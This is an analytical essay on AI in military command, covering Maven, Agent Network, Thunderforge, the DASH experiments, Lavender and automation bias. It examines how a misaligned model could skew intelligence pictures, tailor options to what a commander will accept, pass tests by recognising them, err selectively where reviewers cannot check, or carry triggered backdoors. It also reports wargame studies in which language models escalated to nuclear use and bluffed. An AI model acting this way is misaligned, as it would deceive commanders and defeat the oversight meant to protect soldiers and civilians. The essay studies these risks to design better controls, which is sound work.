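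The listening post that intercepted the message had translated the phrase as two comrades, not two ships. NSA staff had also joined two separate messages into one. Hanyok showed that the North Vietnamese probably composed the first of them before the destroyers opened fire, but the translation did not highlight the times that would have revealed this. The analysts were unsure whether the message concerned that night's events and settled the matter by what Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss", but the translation did not mention their doubt. Two of the five pieces of evidence McNamara listed for the attack came from this one document, which is the double counting in the example above.

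Fusion software could likewise leave reports out, relabel them, merge them and drop the uncertainty. The omissions behind the figure of nearly 90 percent could not have caused the strikes, because the NSA issued its first summary about six hours after the translation, when McNamara had already released the strikes. But the omissions did shape the official account afterwards, including the material the Senate received when it investigated in 1968.

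The NSA's director of policy, Louis Giles, rejected the charge of skewing in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that no attack had occurred, but argued that the agency had sent all its intercept reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and other customers, and had meant the chronology only for internal use. He added that Johnson knew of the doubt over "comrades" and "boats". Hanyok replied that the directors of two agencies had wanted the chronology as a joint review, and that nobody had settled the doubt by going back to the Vietnamese text.

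If Giles is right about distribution, the men deciding on the strikes relied on a single misleading translation even though contrary reports were available, which in one way makes the case a better warning.

The analogy is limited because the case does not show that selected intelligence can push an unwilling government into war. The administration had drafted its resolution two months earlier and wanted an occasion to use it. The NSA also did not control all the information available. The on-scene commander had reported his doubts, and officials at the CIA and the State Department shared them. Many of these officials kept quiet because Johnson disliked uncertainty, so the problem was a lack of candour more than a lack of information.

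Six weeks later, on 18 September, two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts that their crews took for hostile boats. The Joint Chiefs prepared another strike but first ordered a search of the area, which found no debris or oil. Johnson did not retaliate. Hanyok does not say that the search led to that decision, but it let commanders check the report without relying on the people who had made it.

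### Other sources of information

Commanders today also have reconnaissance units, allies, open sources and staffs of their own, and any of these might expose a false picture. How much protection they give depends on how many of them now use the same platform.

The American military's Maven system takes in drone video, satellite images, radar and signals intelligence, so most of what technical sensors collect for a large headquarters can pass through the software before an officer sees it. A commander can also radio a patrol to ask what is on a riverbank and get an answer from someone who has looked. But patrols cover little ground, and headquarters has to know where to send them.

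The staff is the most exposed of these checks. In the speech that Harper reported, James Mazol said Maven is going to the National Guard Bureau as well as the commands. A second officer who checks a report by opening the same map adds very little, and much less than staff who can still open the raw video or phone the unit that collected it.

Allied reports are partly independent, although NATO and some of its members are adopting Maven too. CSIS describes a Maven function that automatically sends releasable products to partner networks, so an ally's report that appears to confirm an American detection could be based on that same detection. An ally's own agents, aircraft and intercepts still provide a check, as long as its officers say which of their reports come from those sources.

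Open sources are harder for any one platform to control. A misaligned model could not remove a city's fall from the news, and a commander can read newspapers or buy commercial satellite images. But in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's invented case, social media posts reach the analysts through the same software as everything else. News reports are also of little use for finding small targets, such as four trucks under trees.

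No public figure shows what share of a commander's information arrives through Maven alone. The overlap between Maven and her other sources looks large for technical sensors and staff work, and smaller for direct human reports, allied collection and the press. She can use the sources outside Maven only if she has time. Stanley said that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day, and no headquarters could send a patrol to look at each one. A decision to abandon a city or open a new front usually takes days, which is long enough to send an aircraft or call an ally if somebody doubts the picture enough to check.

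## Planning: who writes the options

Even a commander with an accurate map usually chooses among plans that other people have drawn up. Planning starts from the *commander's intent*, a short statement of what the operation is for, what the force has to achieve and how things should stand when it ends. The staff works out the details, such as which brigade crosses which bridge. US Army doctrine requires each course of action to be suitable to the mission, feasible with the forces available, acceptable in the losses and resources it would involve, complete, and clearly different from the other plans.

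These tests leave a lot to judgement. Staff officers decide which ideas to drop before anyone develops them, how the enemy will probably respond, and how much each criterion counts in the final comparison. The commander may see only the resulting ranking. Suppose the staff score two plans from 1 to 3 on speed and on protecting the force. Plan A gets 3 for speed and 1 for protection, and plan B gets 1 and 2. With equal weights, A wins by 4 points to 3. If protection counts three times as much as speed, B wins by 7 to 6.

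A commander can limit her staff's influence on the decision by giving them detailed guidance at the start, watching them war-game the plans, or sending them back to write another plan. These checks take time, and saving time is the main reason armed forces want AI in planning. The Army's experimental planning tool, COA-GPT, is meant to cut the work from days or hours to seconds, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026).

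### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, its most direct attempt so far to have software prepare options for senior commanders. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options "within seconds". The CDAO leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Agent Network builds on Palantir's command-and-control software. Lumbra, a newer company run by veterans, provides the technology for coordinating the agents.

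The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. That assurance does not cover drafting the options, a job the department is giving to the software.

MeriTalk reports that the first uses are decision-making and predictive targeting, and officials expect the agents to recommend courses of action. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's own list of uses is wider and begins with campaign planning, which can cover months of operations. Officials also want a common network so that units do not each build their own tools. This would save money and effort, but headquarters on three continents could then get their options from the same software.

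Other planning agents are appearing alongside it. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), submitted to a House subcommittee in May, says that Stanley's office was developing a separate "agentic" project with European Command and funding an AI tool for supply decisions at Indo-Pacific Command. It also says that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's office platform, had deployed more than 60,000 agents. Most probably do clerical work, but a planner could use one to draft an option and pass it on without the commander learning that a model wrote it.

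Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that a Pentagon intelligence security official outside the program described tracking every agent's performance as a major challenge. In the same article, Vishal Sikka, a former senior executive of the software company SAP, raises a more basic doubt. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, or fragment of text, that it produces. Sikka argues that it will therefore make things up when a task needs more computation than its tokens allow. This is a good reason not to ask a chatbot to calculate fuel for 200 aircraft, but a weaker objection to an agent that passes the calculation to an ordinary program and reports the answer.

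The Pentagon promised testing and operational evaluation when it launched Agent Network, but no results are public.

### Thunderforge

Thunderforge, an older project, gives AI a somewhat different role. Its agents would simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action, MeriTalk reported. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for the system. It was to combine Scale's agents with Anduril's Lattice software and Microsoft's language models, and to go first to Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

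Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reports that Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, its annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. The command tested some of the functions in a tabletop exercise that June. An IEEE Spectrum article, excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, describes several agents that criticise a war plan from the standpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners missed. The developers also intended to let the agents search internal databases and run military simulations.

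Thunderforge was then at an early stage, and there is no public evidence that either command has since adopted it for real plans. Both commands are now partners in Agent Network, which may have taken over some of Thunderforge's work, though the Pentagon has not said so.

An AI that critiques plans has less influence than one that writes them, because people still write the plan. But it could lead officers to reject a plan by finding twenty faults in it and two in its rival. An agent that "refines" a plan falls between the two, and after enough refinements the officers may have written very little of it.

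### The DASH experiments

The best public evidence on how well machines write military options comes from three US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers worked with *battle managers*, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and had about two weeks to build tools for them. The first sprint took place in April, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. The Air Force said the software made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

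DASH 2, in July, covered the choice of weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Six companies and one Air Force team built tools, and crews working without them competed against crews that had them. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the experiment, said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) works this out as a 400-fold difference in speed. (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives ten seconds, which hardly matters.)

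Claude added that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example, a plan that used a heat-seeking weapon without allowing for cloud. An officer who knows the weapon would catch this, but one hurrying through ten plans might not.

The official account was more positive. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, Henley reported that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Both accounts may be right, since software that matches people will still make many mistakes if people do. Henley also reported that one adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70 percent to more than 90.

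The counts of options are harder to reconcile. Henley reported that machines generated 30 times more options than people, and that two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At Claude's rate, a human team would write about 11 plans an hour, so 6,000 is more than 500 times as many. The Air Force has not explained what it counted in each case.

Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to read the solutions to a single problem. In practice software would have to shorten the list, and how it ranked the options would then matter more than how many there were.

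DASH 3, held in September, set broader problems, such as protecting a disabled ship or moving aircraft from a damaged base. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people wrote. People took about 19 minutes, and the software took less than a minute.

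| Experiment and source | Machine | People |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, Claude | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, some not viable | 3 plans in about 16 minutes |
| DASH 2, Henley | Answers in under 10 seconds, accuracy "on par" with people | No separate figures |
| DASH 3, Henley | Under 1 minute, 97% viable for the best tool | About 19 minutes, 48% viable |

The 97 percent score came from one of seven tools, and the Air Force did not publish scores for the rest. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). He had deliberately taken the human participants outside their normal training, and they had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar, unclassified data under time pressure. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written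 guidance so that its software could read them. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

DASH 3 also did not fully test the fault that Claude had described. The simulation could not handle weather properly, so people added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. A tool could therefore do well in the experiment and still send a heat-seeking weapon into cloud.

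Still, the result is impressive, and the tools are likely to improve. It also raises a problem for human review. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programs, told the Air & Space Forces Association's conference that people can check AI in narrow uses because they have a fair idea of what the answer should look like. The DASH 3 participants lacked that intuition in the situation they were given. Their own plans failed half the time, so they were poorly placed to spot the 3 percent of the machine's plans that were bad.

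### How much the author of the options can gain

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out the value of writing the options in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In what economists call the *agenda-setter model*, an official proposes a level of public spending to voters, who can only accept it or fall back on a default. The model also applies to a commander who is given only one plan.

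Put the possible outcomes on a line, with the commander's ideal at 0. She dislikes an outcome more the further it is from 0 in either direction. If she rejects the plan, she gets the default outcome, d. She will therefore accept any plan x for which

|x| ≤ |d|.

Suppose the enemy is breaking through and doing nothing would lead to −10. She will accept anything up to +10 (the model assumes she says yes at exactly +10, where she is indifferent). If the front is quiet and doing nothing would lead to −2, she will accept only up to +2. An adviser who wants the outcome as high as possible can therefore get one five times further from her ideal in the crisis than on the quiet day.

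The adviser can do this without hiding anything. In Aghion and Tirole's model the superior defers because she lacks the facts, but here she may know exactly what the plan would do and sign it anyway because the alternative is worse. Asking for more plans does not help if the same author writes them all. An adviser who has to submit three plans could offer +9, +12 and −11, and the superior would pick +9.

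As long as she judges the default correctly, she never ends up worse off than if she had done nothing. She only misses the chance to choose a plan near 0 that nobody showed her. That protection disappears if the adviser also controls her picture of the situation. If doing nothing would really lead to −2 but the software makes it look like −10, she will accept +10 and end up 8 points further from her ideal than if she had refused.

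A second planner narrows the range of plans the first can get approved. If another team, working separately, offers a plan at −3, the commander can choose that instead, so the first adviser can get no more than +3. The second team helps even if it is biased and no wiser than the first, as long as it wants something different. If each team knows about the other, both have a reason to move their plans closer to 0 to win her approval.

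| Situation | Plans the commander would accept | Most the first adviser can get |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet day, default −2 | −2 to +2 | +2 |
| Crisis, default −10 | −10 to +10 | +10 |
| Crisis, with a second planner offering −3 | −3 to +3 | +3 |
| Crisis, with a second planner that also offers +10 | −10 to +10 | +10 |

The last row shows the result when the second planner runs on a copy of the same model with the same aims. Thunderforge's critic agents would protect a commander much better if they used a different model from the one that wrote the plan.

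A commander can also amend a plan or demand a new one, which Romer and Rosenthal's voters could not do. This reduces the plan author's advantage when the commander has a week to decide, but much less when she has only ten minutes.

Contributors to Harvard's Belfer Center argue that AI agents could reduce groupthink and favour-seeking in war planning. A model that writes a rival plan would do this best if the staff still wrote its own. But the savings from AI come from having fewer staff. Jensen's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a CSIS study partly funded by the Pentagon's AI office, finds that smaller staffs generate better options faster than large legacy ones. Jensen also wants officers to verify the AI's recommendations and take over if the networks fail, which will be difficult for a small staff that has stopped planning by hand.

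### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested what language models choose when they make the decisions themselves. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations with five models. In each run, eight copies of the same model each controlled an invented country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peaceful diplomacy to a nuclear strike, while another model described the consequences. Some runs began peacefully and others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

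All five models escalated in some runs, often unpredictably, and they tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training behaved most erratically. Developers have long since replaced all five models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games in which two models led rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action did not have to match. The possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

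The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefield use, in 95 percent of the games, but full strategic nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give in or withdraw. They also signaled actions they did not intend to take. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it knew the game was about to end, so testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look cautious.

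These results are weak evidence of how often a fielded planning system would recommend a nuclear strike. The models had no military data or doctrine, the researchers wrote the list of actions, and no officer could reject the models' choices. Bluffing an opponent in a game is also very different from misleading one's own commander. Payne himself argues that such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against how people reason. By contrast, the DASH 3 tools worked from a fixed set of data on problems with checkable answers, and Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations.

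The objection is not decisive, because armed forces are adapting commercial models rather than building their own. Adaptation might remove a tendency to escalate, or it might leave the tendency in place and only improve the model's military vocabulary. Public tests of adapted models in comparable crises would help show which, but the Pentagon has released none.

### Bias and aims

A planning model with a *bias* towards escalation might offer a commander three plans that all begin with air strikes. A bias is a consistent tilt in the options that serves no goal of the model's own. It can come from the data or from what the developers chose to measure. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, warns against relying too heavily on numbers and recalls the "body count" of enemy dead by which Robert McNamara's Pentagon judged progress in Vietnam. A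 planning tool that scored plans by targets destroyed could repeat that mistake much faster.

Biased options can lose a war without putting the model in control. An adviser pursuing an aim of its own would adjust its proposals to what the commander would accept, while a tool with a fixed bias would not. In the agenda-setter example, the biased tool might propose +3 every time, which she would reject when the default is −2 and accept when it is −10. The adviser with its own aim would propose +2 in the first case and +10 in the second, the most she would accept each time. A planner that shared her aims would propose 0 both times.

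Testers could look for this pattern by giving a model the same problem many times and changing only how bad inaction would be. Proposals that kept moving to the edge of what the commander would accept would be much more worrying than a steady tilt, which developers can measure and correct. But a model that recognised the test could propose 0 until it ended, so a clean result would be reassuring only if the test looked like ordinary work.

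## Approval: when a human signature changes the outcome

An officer can still refuse every option that software offers her. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). But requiring a human signature limits a misaligned model only if it changes some outcomes.

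### Testing whether approval is real

One way to judge a reviewer is to ask how often the outcome would change if the software's recommendations went straight through without her, and in which cases. The number of rejections does not answer this. Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are bad, and compare three reviewers:

| Reviewer | Rejected | Bad ones approved | Bad share of those approved |
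|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Rejects every tenth one unread | 100 | About 90 | 10% |
| Reads them, catches 80 bad ones and wrongly rejects 20 good ones | 100 | 20 | 2.2% |

A reviewer who rejects every tenth recommendation without reading it changes as many outcomes as one who reads them all and rejects a tenth, but the strikes he approves are, on average, no better than those on the software's original list.

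The harm also depends on which 20 bad recommendations the careful reviewer misses. If she misses them at random, they will do roughly average harm. But to get one particular strike approved, a model would need her to miss only that one, and her record would still look excellent.

A military that cannot remove its reviewers during a war to see what changes could instead mix recommendations it knows are bad with the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-ray scans of passengers' bags. The count would not show whether the system had stopped proposing what its reviewers tend to reject, which is the effect Aghion and Tirole warned about.

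### How much time the published rates allow

The best-known figure for Maven is 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware, citing The Register, attributes it to Vice Admiral Whitworth at a Palantir conference in March 2026, but that is doubtful because he no longer ran NGA by then. The number may also have started as a goal. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of the 18th Airborne Corps, called 1,000 tactical decisions an hour the "ultimate goal" for the system and its soldiers.

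The figures for strikes are firmer. CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Cameron Stanley's total of 13,000 in the first 38 days comes to about 342 a day. For comparison, *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott 2024) cites the Israeli Air Force's announcement that it hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign in Gaza.

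The table below shows how long reviewers could spend on each item if 20 of them, about as many people as in the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell, were on duty around the clock and did nothing else. The staffing is an assumption, since none of these sources gives the number of reviewers.

| Figure | Source | Items per hour | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 recommendations an hour | Whitworth, in Tom's Hardware | 1,000 | 72 seconds |
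| 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran | CSIS | About 42 | About 29 minutes |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran | Stanley, in Harper | About 14 | About 84 minutes |
| 3,600 targets in 100 hours in Gaza | Elliott | 36 | About 33 minutes |

The recommendation rate is about 70 times the average strike rate in Iran, so the pace of strikes alone would not have forced anyone to sign after 72 seconds. Other assumptions leave much less than 84 minutes per target. If three people each had to look at every target separately, they would have 28 minutes apiece. If they also had to read ten recommendations for each one they approved, they would have less than three minutes each per recommendation.

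Neither CSIS's figure nor Stanley's shows how many people checked each target, how many recommendations they rejected, or what Maven contributed to each strike. Cooper's promise does not settle these questions either. Planners had probably studied many of the first day's targets long before the war, and if so, the final review could safely be short. To apply the test to a strike in Iran, an inquiry would need to establish who or what proposed the target, what separate evidence the approving officer saw, how long she had to decide, and which similar proposals she had rejected.

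The Pentagon now has fewer people to do that sort of work. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing and closed the department's centre for protecting civilians, according to Tom's Hardware.

Elliott made a similar calculation for Israel's military lawyers. He guessed that about ten were reviewing targets at any one time. At 36 targets an hour, each lawyer would have about 17 minutes per target, and he thought careful review at that pace was implausible. A former military lawyer replied beneath the article that lawyers need not review every file, and that well-trained commanders can resolve many legal questions themselves. This is a fair objection to measuring review by the number of lawyers, but someone still has to do the checking.

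### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado, whose two crew members died. Ten days later Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In both cases the system had misidentified the aircraft as an incoming missile.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures in which an automated decision aid made an error and the Army's established practice was to default to the automated settings. *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, points out that people were in the loop both times but did not understand what the system was doing.

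Removing the crews would not have saved either aircraft. But these are two cases that went wrong, and other crews may have stopped false launches that nobody wrote about. Measuring what the crews contributed would require a record of every time the system called for a launch. The decisions to fire were also less careless than they look, because a crew that believes a missile is coming towards it risks a great deal by waiting.

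CNAS reports that after the second shootdown the military effectively took Patriot out of service for the rest of the invasion. Commanders learned about the fault quickly because the missing aircraft were their own. They would probably have taken longer to notice if the system had wrongly fired on things they were not keeping track of.

Human judgement can also change the outcome for the worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

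### Lavender

The most detailed public allegation that approval became a formality concerns the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, describes an AI system that marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The article draws on anonymous accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI in this work. Elliott notes that four sources said the system had at one point marked 37,000 men.

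According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without requiring them to check why the machine had chosen each name or to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said reviewers usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. Another, whom Ednews quotes from the Guardian's report, said he handled dozens of targets a day and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

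Reviewing fifty targets at 20 seconds each takes about 17 minutes. Unless this officer had many other duties, the number of targets did not force him to hurry. More likely, his superiors did not ask him to spend longer on each one. One officer told +972 that they were "always pressuring us, to provide more targets", in a passage that Ynetnews reproduces.

Ynetnews reports that the IDF approved extensive use of Lavender after intelligence staff checked a random sample of its predictions and concluded that 90 percent were accurate. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on Lavender's list, about 3,700 of them were there by mistake. There is no public count of how many of those the army attacked. Checking that a target was a man would have caught any women marked by mistake, but none of the men.

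The IDF rejects this account. The Washington Times (2024) reported its statement that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that analysts must verify each target independently. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. Elliott observes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. He thinks both sides may be largely right, with the IDF describing how the process was supposed to work and the officers describing what people did under pressure.

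In December 2024 a Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, added evidence from more than a dozen people, many of them also anonymous. Lavender scored each person's likelihood of belonging to a militant group as a percentage. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number could raise the score. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction. At the start of the war the army reduced this to one, and in some cases poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. The Post found that vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours.

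Kahn and colleagues, citing the Post, conclude that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. The three-minute minimum is evidence against 20 seconds as a general rule. But a source also told the Post that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which supports the most serious part of +972's account. Review probably varied a lot from one team to another. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research centre, cautions in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims without access to the army's systems.

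The Post's sources also said that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. A former senior official doubted that the staff who prepared the reports always knew. A commander who wanted to check the algorithm's findings more closely therefore could not have identified them.

People chose the criteria, relaxed the rules on corroboration and wanted more targets, so none of this amounts to AI control. But these accounts suggest that an army at war can drop its checks within days, and that reviewers who worked this way would have put up little resistance to a misaligned model.

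### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Both are hard to measure in war because investigators seldom know what the reviewer would have decided without the machine.

Horowitz and Kahn measured this directly in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

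In most rounds, participants answered, received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Each round had only two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so it should have contradicted the participant in about half the rounds. If participants rarely changed an answer the adviser agreed with, they switched to the adviser's answer in nearly half of the disagreements.

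Participants with a middling background in AI switched most often after its advice, 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, while those who got none right switched more than 25 percent of the time. Switching was sometimes right, since half of the advice was correct.

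The task was much simpler than judging a target in a city, and the participants were not soldiers. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets changed their answer to match wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the other group. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

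This is the best evidence that training helps. But cadets are not experienced targeting officers, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of their training from the effect of who West Point admits. The comparison group also took part three years earlier, before chatbots were common.

Both groups also apparently rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time. But that figure probably includes people who were right from the start and had nothing to change, because the number of trials in the analysis matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

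All the participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, but an officer reviewing recommended targets sees the machine's answer first and may never form her own. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which nobody acts because the software raised no alert. For both reasons, reviewers in a real headquarters might depend on the software more than these results imply.

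### Random and selective errors

Armed forces can make human approval count for more in several ways, and how well each works depends on whether the software errs at random or selectively, with its errors concentrated in certain cases. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example of selective error that requires no hidden aim, in which a model understates the expected harm to civilians when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. They also describe tampered models that behave normally in tests and act against their operators only when triggered by a particular condition. A misaligned model might decide for itself when to act against its operators.

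Training reviewers is the most obvious improvement, and the West Point results suggest that it could roughly halve the amount of wrong advice they accept when errors are random. Those results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds, in which one of the three features was completely hidden, because nobody could verify the advice. A system that erred selectively would do so in cases like these, where reviewers cannot check its advice.

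Training may even help such a system. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested. It is sensible to trust a tested adviser more, but a model that performs well in every test will earn trust it may not deserve. A review of earlier research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

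Sampling and audit work very well against random errors. If a fraction p of recommendations are bad, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one recommendation in ten is bad, a sample of 50 is more than 99 percent likely to contain at least one. If only one in a thousand is bad, that chance falls to about 5 percent, and auditors would need to examine about 3,000 recommendations to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. A model that misled its commander only on the few decisions that mattered most could easily stay below one in a thousand. Auditors can improve their odds by examining every recommendation with serious consequences and sampling the rest.

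An audit of past recommendations has one advantage over a test: the model cannot predict which ones people will check. But the auditors need information from outside the system, or they will repeat its mistakes, and an audit of recommendations misses any target the software left off the list. An audit also helps only if someone acts on the result. According to reports, a check of a sample from Lavender found an error rate of about 10 percent, and the army decided that this was acceptable. Elliott adds that, according to +972's sources, the army's intelligence unit widened the search criteria during the first weeks of the war. If it did so after taking the sample, the 90 percent accuracy figure no longer described the longer list.

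Rosen and Anderson-Samways want people to review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle, and they want the military to name one person as accountable for each engagement and keep readable records of the model's reasoning. Accountability gives an officer a reason to check a target more carefully, but no new information about it. The records would help investigators only if the recorded reasoning actually produced the recommendation.

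Slower procedures for sensitive targets can take little time away from the others. In the earlier calculation, 20 reviewers handled 342 targets a day. If 17 of those targets, about 5 percent, were sensitive and each received eight hours of work, the reviewers would still have about an hour for each of the others. Extra time helps with random errors because staff can find a second source, telephone the unit that made the report or send an aircraft to look.

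The weak point of a selective system is the decision about which targets are sensitive enough for slower review. If the software identifies the buildings, it can label a clinic as a warehouse and so send it through the faster procedure. To prevent this, people would have to draw up the list of protected places from other sources and check every target against it themselves. Even then, a model could pursue its aim through many ordinary targets, none of which would trigger a slower review. In Gaza, according to the Post's sources, the slower procedure required two human sources, and commanders dropped that requirement as soon as they wanted more speed.

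### Writing the commander's intent into the system

Annett and Giordano argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that final approval comes too late to give people control, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets by the time a person decides whether to approve a strike. If people had to approve all of those earlier steps too, the software would lose most of its speed. Annett and Giordano propose translating the commander's intent into limits and priorities that apply to every step the software takes.

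The design proposal describes the software's behaviour as a spectrum. The slow end covers things that rarely change, such as the purpose of the operation and the policies that govern it, and the fast end covers reactions to local conditions. A weighting function determines how strongly each part of the spectrum affects what the system does, so that a sudden opportunity cannot override the purpose of the mission. The proposal reports no tests of the design.

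Some limits of this kind would be easy to enforce with an ordinary program outside the AI. The program could block any strike within 500 metres of a listed hospital, whether the AI recommended the strike by mistake or deliberately, and it would not get tired. It would need to get the hospital's position from a source the AI could not alter.

Priorities are less reliable when the model has to interpret them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that learns to make decisions "coherent with existing doctrine" and then does badly against an enemy who fights in an unfamiliar way. The developers would have specified the goal correctly, but it would not carry over to the new conditions. A misaligned model could also stay within the wording of its instructions while pursuing a different goal.

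In the earlier example, all three of the planning model's plans for retaking a town left a nearby port undefended. If the commander had written beforehand that two battalions must stay at the port, a simple program could have counted the battalions there in each plan and rejected all three. The program could not have discovered that the model had exaggerated the minefields on the remaining route. The commander would also have had to think of the port before planning began, and a commander's intent is normally short because nobody can list everything that might matter.

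Annett and Giordano accept that their approach would move authority from decisions in the moment to the design of the system. The engineers who turn a commander's sentences into numerical weights would share her authority, and she would need a way to check that the weights matched what she had said.

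## Execution: which forces would act on a machine's orders

An approved plan has no effect until crews load the trucks and fly the aircraft. If a model has only steered the commander's decisions, crews will carry out the plan as usual, but a model that tried to block or direct forces itself would be working against the commander's orders.

### Why a force is easier to stop than to direct

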